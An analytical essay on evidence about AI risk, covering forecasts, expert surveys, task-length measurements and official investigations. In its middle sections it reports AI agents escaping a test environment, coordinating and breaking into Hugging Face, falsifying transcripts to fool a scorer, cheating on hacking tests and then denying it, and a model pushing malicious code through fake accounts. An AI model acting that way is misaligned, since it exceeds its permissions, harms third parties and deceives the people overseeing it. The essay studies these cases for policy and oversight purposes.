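- Progress stalls. AI quickly does tasks that take people hours, but it remains unreliable and needs a lot of help. Passenger aircraft followed this pattern: their speed rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off.
- Progress slows. AI becomes a useful assistant that can use a computer and correct some of its own mistakes. The comparison is with antibiotics, where discoveries slowed after the 1960s.
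- Progress continues. AI completes many professional tasks that would take a person a month, with people giving high-level directions. This resembles the steady growth in the power of computer chips.
- Progress accelerates. AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work and pursues broad goals on its own, much as DNA sequencing improved faster than exponentially after 2000.

The OECD considered all four scenarios plausible, and Bengio and colleagues reported little agreement among experts about which was most likely. An official can use them to check whether a policy would still make sense if progress stalled or accelerated. Having four scenarios is no reason to give each a 25% chance. The scenarios describe capability, not harm, so even the fastest doesn't include a catastrophe.

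In a pilot study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with good records of prediction. The superforecasters' median rose to 18% for a future in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. So the two groups' medians differed by a factor of more than two on a fairly well-defined question, and much of the gap disappeared once they assumed a particular level of capability.

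Another of the institute's forecasts already looks far too low. Experts gave a 50% chance that AI would reach 55% accuracy on undergraduate-level problems from FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by 2027, and 75% accuracy by 2030. In July 2026, the UN Panel reported that the best score on FrontierMath had risen from 19% in January 2025 to 88%. The forecast and the reported scores may not cover exactly the same problems, but AI seems to have passed the level experts expected in 2030 within months of the forecast's publication in the Safety Report.

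FrontierMath problems have right answers and the scores are public, so anyone can see that the experts' forecasts were too cautious. Forecasters of catastrophe get no such feedback. The experts' error is a reason to expect faster progress than they predict, but it does not in itself justify raising the probability of a catastrophe, which also depends on safeguards, what people choose to do with AI, and how well the rest of society copes.

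### What the surveyed experts believe

When the reports' writers say that experts disagree, it's natural to ask how many are on each side. Surveys give a partial answer.

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), and 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. This is a fairly modest claim, since a researcher could agree with it while thinking that the chance of a catastrophe was one in a thousand.

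Field also found that experts tended to see AI either as a tool that people can control or as an agent that they might be unable to control. Many respondents didn't know the basic arguments about catastrophic risk. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI system with almost any goal would have reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The disagreement may therefore come partly from differences in what experts have read, and not only from the evidence. But knowing an argument doesn't make it correct, and people who find the danger implausible have less reason to study it.

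The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, received 475 responses, mostly from academics, to the survey for its *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research* (2025). Of the respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks. About 70% opposed halting research towards it until scientists had a way to control it fully. These results are compatible with Field's. Many researchers seem to believe that the dangers deserve attention, that building the most dangerous systems will require new methods, and that research should continue.

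Both surveys have two common weaknesses: their samples are small relative to the field, and people who care about a subject are more likely to answer questions about it. The surveys are also old by the standards of AI. Respondents who doubted current methods in early 2025 were judging models that scored below 20% on FrontierMath.

Surveys that ask directly for the probability of a catastrophe have a more basic problem. Nobody can check a 5% chance of human extinction the way a pollster checks a voting survey against the election result or a weather forecaster checks whether it rained. Respondents may also have different events, dates and assumptions about government action in mind, so the median of their answers may not estimate any one thing. Such surveys do establish that many informed people don't consider the probability negligible, which is useful to know, but averaging experts' beliefs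 doesn't measure the probability itself.

### How quickly the evidence ages

A researcher might test a model in mid-2025 and publish the result that autumn. The Safety Report could then cite it in February 2026. If an official read its summary of the result that December, the test would be about 18 months old.

The UN Panel cites research finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert, has been doubling every four to seven months. Over 18 months, the length would grow by a factor of about 6 if it doubled every seven months and about 23 if it doubled every four. If an 18-month-old result put the length at half an hour, an official who took that result as current would underestimate the length, which would have grown to between three and eleven hours.

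Comparisons of task length are easy to get wrong, because the length of task an AI agent can complete depends on the success rate required. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues highlighted the finding that agents could reliably (about 80% of the time) complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. At a 50% success rate, they could complete tasks that take a person just over two hours.

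The measurements come from METR, an American research organisation that tests AI systems. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR estimated a task length for Claude Opus 4.5 of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, then a record, but only 27 minutes at 80%. By 21 February 2026, METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%.

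| Success rate | 2026 Safety Report | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Just over 2 hours | 4 hours 49 minutes | 14 hours 30 minutes |
| 80% | 25–30 minutes | 27 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes |

The Safety Report was out of date within weeks of publication. The newest figures are roughly seven times the report's at a 50% success rate and a little over twice the report's at 80%. Comparing the report's half hour with the newest headline figure of 14.5 hours would wrongly suggest a 29-fold improvement, because those two figures use different success rates.

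Even the matched figures are uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that its updated set of tasks contained relatively few that the latest models couldn't do, so the tests can't establish how much more those models can do. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) also mentions a correction to a modelling error and a set of notes on the limits of the measure. In the online discussion *METR Time Horizons*, one participant found the growing gap between the 50% and 80% figures strange, because they had historically risen together, and relayed a suggestion that noise had inflated the recent 50% figures. The 80% figures are probably the safer guide for now. Extrapolating from February, they would have reached about three to six hours by December 2026 if they kept doubling every four to seven months.

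An AI that can complete longer tasks is not proportionally more dangerous. The tasks tested are mostly tidy software problems, without the missing information and shifting requirements of real work, and the results have no direct bearing on whether someone can obtain a pathogen. Some kinds of evidence also go out of date faster than others. A documented cyberattack remains a fact, and a finding that AI can do something usually remains true of later models, which is why the UN Panel describes some older results on AI research skills as "a floor, not a ceiling". But a finding that AI can't yet do something may be wrong within months, so a reader should generally start by checking the most reassuring passages in a risk report, such as those on what current systems lack, against newer evidence. Some worrying findings go out of date too, because companies improve their safeguards and an attack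 that worked on last year's model may fail on this year's.

### Testing the evidence dilemma

Findings about AI go out of date quickly, which is the main reason both reports give so much space to the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting on thin evidence and waiting while people may be exposed to harm. The dilemma describes the problem accurately, but it is a weaker argument about what to do than it may seem.

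A review of the literature refutes the common objection that governments should not regulate until the science is settled, because waiting is also a decision and can do harm. It also refutes the opposite view, that the high stakes justify any precaution, because a bad rule can waste money, slow useful medical research and weaken computer security by keeping good tools from defenders.

An official can't learn from the dilemma which mistake is worse. Suppose a government could screen orders for synthetic DNA to make it harder to buy the material for a dangerous virus. Suppose also that screening costs $100 million a year, that a deliberate pandemic would cost $1 trillion, and that screening would prevent half of such attacks. The policy pays for itself if the annual probability of an attack is greater than 1 in 5,000 (the $100 million cost of screening divided by the losses it would prevent,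 half of $1 trillion). These numbers are invented, but any real decision has the same structure. The official needs to know whether the probability is above the threshold, and the reports don't contain an estimate.

Sometimes a rough judgement is enough. If a measure has only minor drawbacks and the possible loss is enormous, the break-even probability may be so low that almost nobody would object to acting. If the measure has serious drawbacks, as a ban on training more capable models would, reasonable people who accept every finding in both reports can still disagree about it. They may disagree about probabilities, which is a scientific question, or about how much present benefit to give up for protection from an uncertain danger, which is not.

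The UN Panel's warning about acting too late deserves more weight when the harm is harder to reverse, and the three risks differ in this respect. Victims of most cyberattacks can restore their systems and learn something from the attack, so governments can partly learn by experience. A pandemic could kill millions before anyone had finished investigating the first cases. A severe loss of control is by definition irreversible, or nearly so. The case for acting before the evidence is firm is therefore strongest for the risks with the weakest evidence. This is uncomfortable but not illogical, and it is a reason to examine very closely the argument that these harms are possible, since the case for acting early depends so much on it.

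Governments also have a third option in this dilemma, which is to get evidence sooner. Some of it already exists inside companies, which know what their models did in testing and don't have to publish all of it. Rules on incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and access for outside testers would produce evidence whether or not the worst fears turned out to be right. Several jurisdictions have begun to introduce such measures. After reviewing the obstacles to testing AI and some possible responses, the UN Panel called the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable".

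Elsewhere the Panel wrote that AI agents are a change that "demands action". A review of evidence cannot establish this by itself, because the conclusion also depends on a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. Bengio and colleagues made a similar but more modest judgement when they called contingency planning across several scenarios essential.

### Whose data, and which risks come first

Tucker and colleagues object that the UN Panel relies on developers' data, and the same objection applies to the Safety Report. Readers can check this because Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk beside any reference that an AI company published or where more than half the authors are company employees. In their table of trends in real-world cyberattacks, 11 of the 14 works quoted have an asterisk. Every source for their chart comparing AI with experts on tasks relevant to biological and chemical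 weapons is a document from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

The reports rely on company data because nobody else has the information. Only the company that runs a chatbot can see what attackers ask it to do, and outsiders often can't test a model before its release or without its safeguards. Leaving out company data would make the reports less informative without making them neutral. But the reports still depend on the companies. Readers can use the asterisks to discount a source, but the asterisks don't show how much to discount it or in which direction.

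It is hard to guess which way a company's interests would bias its reports. It might play down dangers to avoid regulation. It might also exaggerate what its model can do, because a system that finds flaws experts missed for 27 years is an impressive product. It could do both by publishing a frightening test result with assurances about its safeguards. The best remedy is confirmation from someone with different interests. The Firefox figures help because the browser's developers, not the AI model's, count the bugs. Biology has much less of this confirmation, so the evidence that AI gives novices substantial practical help is weaker.

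The UN Panel itself says that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share, and that without independent testing, assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. The Panel is therefore open about its dependence on company data, but its statement makes the objection to that dependence more serious, because its findings rest partly on the same selective disclosures.

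Tucker and colleagues also complained that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives catastrophic risk prominence without explaining why. They are right that the explanation is missing, since the Panel says it focuses on "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks but gives no criteria for "pressing". Their claim about prominence is weaker. In the executive summary, the paragraph on catastrophe comes after sexual deepfakes, deaths linked to flattering chatbots, and disinformation, and most of the seven domains in the main text concern present-day harms and benefits. The Panel's publicity is more forward-looking, and the central warning on its website is that safeguards can't keep up with AI's capabilities.

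Defenders of giving catastrophe a prominent place can argue that even a small chance of an enormous, irreversible harm deserves attention before it happens. Critics can answer that this reasoning works for almost any imaginable disaster unless someone shows that the chance isn't vanishingly small. Both points are sound, and without probabilities neither side can settle the matter by comparing expected harm. (Whether warnings about catastrophe distract the public from present harms is a separate question, which researchers have tested by experiment.)

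The Safety Report follows a rule of focusing on emerging risks, so a reader who thinks privacy matters more can see why it's missing. The UN Panel could adopt a rule too, but the order of its risks would depend on which rule it chose. The Panel estimates that 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their images manipulated into sexualised deepfakes. Ranking risks by the number of known victims would put this harm near the top and an AI-assisted pandemic at the bottom, while ranking them by the worst plausible outcome would put the pandemic first.

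## First-hand findings by official bodies

A synthesis is limited to research that others have already done. Official bodies can get closer to the facts by studying a single incident in detail or by testing AI systems themselves, and prominent examples of both appeared in the second half of 2026. The UN Panel published a study of an attack by AI agents on the company Hugging Face. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from its hacking tests and an account of an incident that began in its own laboratory.

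### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs the leading online repository of AI models and datasets. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems without being told to. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O’Brien write in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that they knew of no earlier public, verified case in which AI models had attacked an uninvolved organisation from start to finish on their own.

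The agents were taking a test of hacking ability, and most were supposed to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to see how much the models could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some tasks may have had no solution. Agents that were stuck found ways to leave one another messages and to reach the internet. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed.

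Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and found that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents already had a shortcut to the answers, but their written reasoning showed that they expected the scorer to disqualify answers obtained improperly. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

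The damage was limited. Hugging Face recovered records of roughly 17,600 agent actions, most of which failed, according to the security company Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*. The agents did gain administrative access to working systems, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models or datasets. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed to relate to hacking tests.

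OpenAI was slow to notice that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and that OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer to ask whether its data were affected. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company traced the attack to its agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. One of its teams had seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July didn't understand the significance of this.

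### What the Panel concluded

The UN Panel's brief came out on 21 September, two months after OpenAI's admission. In the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Yoshua Bengio named three conditions that researchers had long thought could lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

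These conditions are nearly the same as the tendency, ability and opportunity in the 2026 Safety Report, and the incident adds evidence on all three. The agents pursued a passing score in ways OpenAI had not intended, were skilled enough to break into two companies' systems, and worked in a test environment with openings that nobody was watching closely.

The incident had a real victim, but the agents were running in a company's evaluation, so Bengio's phrase "not a laboratory" is only half right. The agents had fewer safeguards than a customer's agent would have, and their tasks may have been impossible. These conditions limit what the incident implies about agents in ordinary use.

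The Panel's immediate lesson was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards are not keeping up with capabilities. It was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It warned that although these agents were stopped, people might not be able to stop more capable ones. It also thought that a local failure could spread across organisations and borders, which would make AI safety partly a matter of collective security.

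The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control or treat the uncertainty as reassuring. It reviewed methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and layered safeguards, as options for governments.

### What evidence the Panel had

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says it drew on disclosures by both companies, METR's investigation and wider research. It doesn't list any direct access to company records, staff or models. OpenAI gave transcripts to the investigators, who published their analysis, and the Panel relied on the published version. The Panel's brief is closer to the events than a literature review but, unlike a government test, it isn't first-hand evidence.

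The investigation was independent, but OpenAI largely set its limits. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. The company chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure or the company's response. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for its experiments.

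Wijk and colleagues reported that, except where they said so, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. The transcripts, about 1,300 in total, were so long that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They stood by their conclusions, but wrote that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some decisions about drafting and redaction. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, called the details of the incident scary and the limits of the investigation terrifying.

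Forlini noted that OpenAI had not published the exact instructions it gave the agents. If the agents were told to succeed at all costs, their misconduct would be less surprising, as with the laboratory experiments in the Safety Report. The Decoder reports that METR would want to investigate thoroughly by running the models itself, seeing complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour.

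The best-informed accounts still differ on why the agents attacked. OpenAI called looking up solutions online a primary driver of the incident, whereas the investigators thought the agents were looking for information about the scorer more than for answers. The Panel may therefore need to revise its brief. Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) reported that the Panel released the brief unedited so that world leaders gathering in New York could read it. The Panel has promised to post updated versions at the same address and list the earlier ones.

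### A security failure or a misaligned AI?

Recorded Future saw the incident mainly as a governance failure. The agents used techniques already familiar from human attacks. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' behavioural safeguards, so it needed stricter isolation, live monitoring and automatic shutdown, but these were inadequate. Recorded Future sells security services and so has a commercial interest in this diagnosis, but OpenAI's own evidence supports it. OpenAI found that a monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that running the models with ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls could make them over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test.

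Even a hundredfold reduction would leave seven of the 700 attacking agents, and a single agent had started the main message board. This estimate is crude because many agents joined the attack only after reading others' messages, but it shows why OpenAI could have both a security failure and a problem with its models' behaviour.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson objected more strongly in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (2026). They argued that the system had worked as built, because harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and enforces the rules weakly. In their view, calling this misalignment shifts the blame from the company to its software. They thought liability for corporate misconduct was reason enough to act, without invoking disputed claims about catastrophe.

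Their account of the cause is compatible with the Panel's. Reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward by a method its developers did not intend, is a standard example of misalignment, and it usually happens because developers rewarded the wrong thing. The set-up also doesn't fully explain the agents' behaviour, since some that found the message board declined to take part, describing the attack as unethical in their written reasoning. Others noted that it was probably unauthorised but carried on.

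Tucker and colleagues have a stronger argument about responsibility, since a company that trains and deploys a badly behaved system is still answerable for it. But the Panel had addressed this. It attributed the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment" and discussed civil liability, though it stressed the difficulty of proving causation and deciding what counts as reasonable care.

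They were also right to be wary of inferring an agent's mental states from its written reasoning. The Panel said that it used words such as "goal" and "cheat" only as shorthand for behaviour, yet it also wrote that agents "willingly" took risks for the benefit of the group. Hugging Face has records of what the agents did, so the evidence of the break-in doesn't depend on such language. Claims about the agents' motives deserve less confidence because they are based partly on the agents' written reasoning.

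In the concealment the Panel describes, the agents tried to falsify their transcripts mainly to fool a scorer, not to escape human control. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained falsified material, all of it small in scale. A person relying on those records could also have been misled, so the finding matters for oversight whatever the agents' purpose.

### What one case can prove

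As of July 2026, one verified case shows that AI agents can leave a developer's test environment and attack another company without human direction. It doesn't show that an irreversible loss of control is possible, because OpenAI stopped the agents once it understood what they were doing. The incident could therefore meet the Panel's definition of loss of control but not the Safety Report's stricter one. The argument about severe outcomes still depends on what more capable agents might do.

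Investigators can also learn almost nothing from one case about how often such incidents happen. To estimate that, they would need to know how many incidents occurred and how many opportunities there were for one. The 700 agents don't count as 700 separate incidents, because they influenced one another. The public heard about this attack because it was serious and had an outside victim, so it is unlikely to be typical.

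More reports followed, but the companies still haven't published the total number of runs, which is needed to calculate an incident rate. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported further cases on 16 September. Ten days later, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating a far larger number. If there were 20,000 incidents, the rate would be one in 1,000 over 20 million runs, but one in a million over 20 billion. Both run totals are invented for illustration. The number of incidents also depends on how minor an event can be and still qualify.

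Covino and colleagues suggested that the US Congress ask OpenAI how often its models try to get around containment, and the whole industry how many such events it has disclosed. They thought existing laws in California, Illinois and New York were unlikely to compel answers. Until a law does, the public will learn about such incidents mainly from companies that choose to disclose them.

### Britain's own tests

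A government agency that runs its own tests can count both the failures and the attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that AISI tested five leading models on hacking tasks in July and found that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. This supports the Panel's view that misaligned behaviour was not confined to one incident, though cheating on a test is much less serious than attacking a company.

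AISI then had an incident of its own, which it disclosed in its *Incident Report*. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI had run one hacking challenge 122 times across several models, giving them access to the open internet and disabling some safety filters. In 10 runs, or about 8%, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and published its report a week later.

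The 8% figure is more informative than a count alone, but it applies to one challenge under deliberately permissive conditions and combines several models that may behave differently. It is not a sound basis for predicting how often an office worker's AI agent will attack a third party.

In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted. AISI improved its security and then investigated the model's behaviour separately, because a test environment should prevent harm however a model behaves.

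In the second investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation and found behaviour that a security review would have missed. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results.

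The July incident is strong evidence against relying on the argument that a model which thinks it is in a simulation would behave better in the real world, because the person Mythos 5 targeted was real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommended that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour can be hard to interpret for a similar reason. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised that they were being tested.

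### The December hacking result

AISI also measures what models can do when told to carry out attacks, using simulated computer networks called cyber ranges that are built for practising them. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a range called The Last Ones, which represents a small and weakly defended company. AISI reported that the model finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

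AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), AISI reported that these two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra finished all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra finished 11 before an unrelated infrastructure problem halted the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy.

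The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). AISI had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, 2026). The National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

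The model succeeded in all 12 runs, which is unlikely to be luck. A model with a 75% success rate would have only about a 3% chance of succeeding every time. But all 12 runs took place on the same network, so they establish the model's reliability there and are much weaker evidence of its reliability on other networks. No security team was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the model a head start.

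GPT-5.6 Sol's failures don't prove that it is harmless. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied private data from Hugging Face during the July attack, although a different, unreleased model did most of the damage. An agent that can't break into a network alone may be able to with help from others.

A range that one model always fails and the next always solves also can't measure the size of the improvement, so a test with graded difficulty is better for that. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing company Irregular, compared the same two generations on real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate was 14% on easy challenges and 17% on hard ones, while GPT-6 Astra's was 63% and 39%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". Both sets of tests therefore support a sharp increase in ability, but Irregular's results also suggest that GPT-6 Astra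 can't break into everything.

### What disabled safeguards and limited access mean

AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards for the December test, so its results show what the models could do for someone who got past the safeguards, not what a member of the public could do with the released versions. The results are still useful because safeguards can fail, and developers of open-weight models (those that anyone can download and modify) can't reliably prevent users from removing them.

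AISI's trends reporting gives some idea of how soon such abilities might spread. It found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to 10 months. OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, according to the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi. If the gap stayed at four to seven months, an open-weight model would match it on hacking tests between January and April 2027. This is a rough extrapolation, and AISI warned that its finding doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the most recent jumps in ability.

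Access is a further limitation, because AISI tests unreleased models under agreements with developers. A developer that disliked its findings could presumably make the next test harder to arrange. The December results covered only OpenAI's models, with other companies' to follow, so they can't show which company's models are the most dangerous. AISI also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, and in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) it wrote that it wanted to work with developers on best practice and was not seeking to mandate requirements for them. There is no sign that these relationships have softened AISI's published work, which includes severe findings about Anthropic's model and an embarrassing account of AISI's own security.

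### Speed, independence and reach

The three kinds of output differ in how quickly they appear, who controls the evidence and how much ground they cover.

| | Speed | Independence | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis: Safety Report and *Preliminary Report* | Three months to about a year | Independent writers, who rely heavily on developers' data for some risks | Many risks and many models |
| Case study: UN Panel's brief | Two months after OpenAI's admission | Independent experts, but OpenAI controlled the main records | One incident and the mechanisms behind it |
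| Government test: AISI | One week for its own incident; about three months after the unveiling of GPT-6 Astra | Its own data, but a government employer and access by agreement | A few models on chosen tasks |

AISI can check for itself what a model did, but it usually needs the company to provide the model. The UN Panel can publish without anyone's permission, but for its brief it had to rely on what OpenAI and the investigators disclosed. The Panel's advantage is its audience of heads of government, and Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI two days after the brief came out. AISI's results are more immediately useful to people who defend computer networks.

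The next synthesis can draw on both, and readers should check whether it states the conditions attached to each. If it summarises the December test as carelessly as the 2026 Safety Report summarised the vulnerability competition, it will report that AI can break into a well-defended company for $50 and leave out the disabled safeguards, the absence of defenders and the head start.

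## Experiments on whether expert and official warnings change minds

Randomised experiments are the best way to test whether warnings from scientists and officials change people's minds. Researchers show a warning to a randomly chosen group, withhold it from another, and ask everyone the same questions. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the warning caused the difference. A poll taken around a report's release has no such comparison group.

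The experiments so far suggest that reading a warning about AI catastrophe makes people find one somewhat more plausible. Researchers have mostly tested headlines, articles and slogans, so the experiments provide less evidence about the effect of official reports.

### Headlines and articles about catastrophe

The most direct test concerns existential risk, the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024. Of the 10,800 participants, 1,500 were British and the rest American. One group saw five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. Other groups saw five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines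 in the style of the *New York Times* so that style would not differ between groups.

In the first experiment, the existential headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, the same average change as if 28 in every 100 readers had moved up one point and the rest hadn't moved. In the third experiment, with 4,800 people, the rise was similar, at 0.25 points. But on a ten-point scale the rise was only 0.31 points, and it wasn't statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four of those would appear significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

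The capability rating also doesn't quite measure concern, because a participant could decide that AI might cause a disaster without becoming more worried about it. Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to cause "or be capable of causing" each problem, and they later realised that this wording might mix up likelihood and impact.

Longer texts can also shift opinion. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested whether people think differently about AI when writers describe it in human terms. In the study, 815 Americans answered questions about AI before and after reading excerpts from three published articles. Most read neutral explanations of chatbots or recommendation systems, but 97 read a "Doomsday" packet about catastrophic risks and major harms. One passage in it warned that AI's capabilities "may soon rival the immense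 power of nuclear weapons".

The Doomsday packet changed readers' views substantially, whereas human-sounding descriptions had little or no effect. But Hou and colleagues paid participants $16.50 and excluded anyone who did badly on a comprehension test, and few people will read a government-backed report that carefully by choice. The researchers included the Doomsday packet only to check that a single session could change opinions. They did not test whether the arguments, the examples or the alarming tone caused the change.

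They chose alarming articles partly because of an earlier experiment on how the media frame AI. In May 2024, about 3,000 Americans read a short definition of AI. Some then read a mock news article of roughly 400 words about its benefits or its risks. On a seven-point scale, those who read about risks rated AI's future effects on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life 0.80 points lower than people who saw only the definition. The article about benefits raised the rating by 0.40 points. Reading about risks also increased support for federal regulation, but by only 0.21 points.

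The comparison was slightly uneven, because the researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article but couldn't apply that filter to the control group, which had no article. The risks described were mostly familiar, such as surveillance and students never learning to write well. The experiment shows that a short article can make people gloomier about AI in general, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a warning about catastrophe. In all of these studies, participants answered soon after reading, so the effects may have faded within days.

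### The distraction argument

Some critics worry that warnings about extinction are so effective that they draw attention away from people whom AI is already harming. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said that concentrating on existential threats "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". The AI researcher Timnit Gebru sees the subject as a diversion by people who have invested heavily in AI companies.

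A British House of Lords committee considered apocalyptic fears exaggerated and wrote that they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The article also criticises wealthy countries for "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering", especially in the global South.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the argument from critics' statements like these. It starts from the claim that talk of existential risk has four effects:

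- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation.
- It helps companies steer public discussion towards the future.
- It leads politicians to write laws about AI that doesn't exist yet.

The argument then adds that these effects distract from the harm AI does today.

Swoboda and colleagues thought most of this was unsupported. They thought ChatGPT's success explained the investment boom more simply. They also noted that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what the argument predicts. They accepted that some trade-offs were possible. Two of the team had a stake in the question. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a six-month pause in AI development, and Carina Prunkl became a lead writer of the 2026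 Safety Report.

Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction argument as it applies to individuals. If it were right, people who saw the existential headlines should have rated present harms as less serious than the control group did. In the first experiment, they instead rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points out of five. In the second, they rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points out of ten lower. This was the result closest to distraction, but it narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11, too small to distinguish from zero. People in that experiment also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

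In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said that talking about long-term dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones. This fairly summarizes the evidence on individuals. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that it does not establish what happens to political agendas, research funding and regulators' attention.

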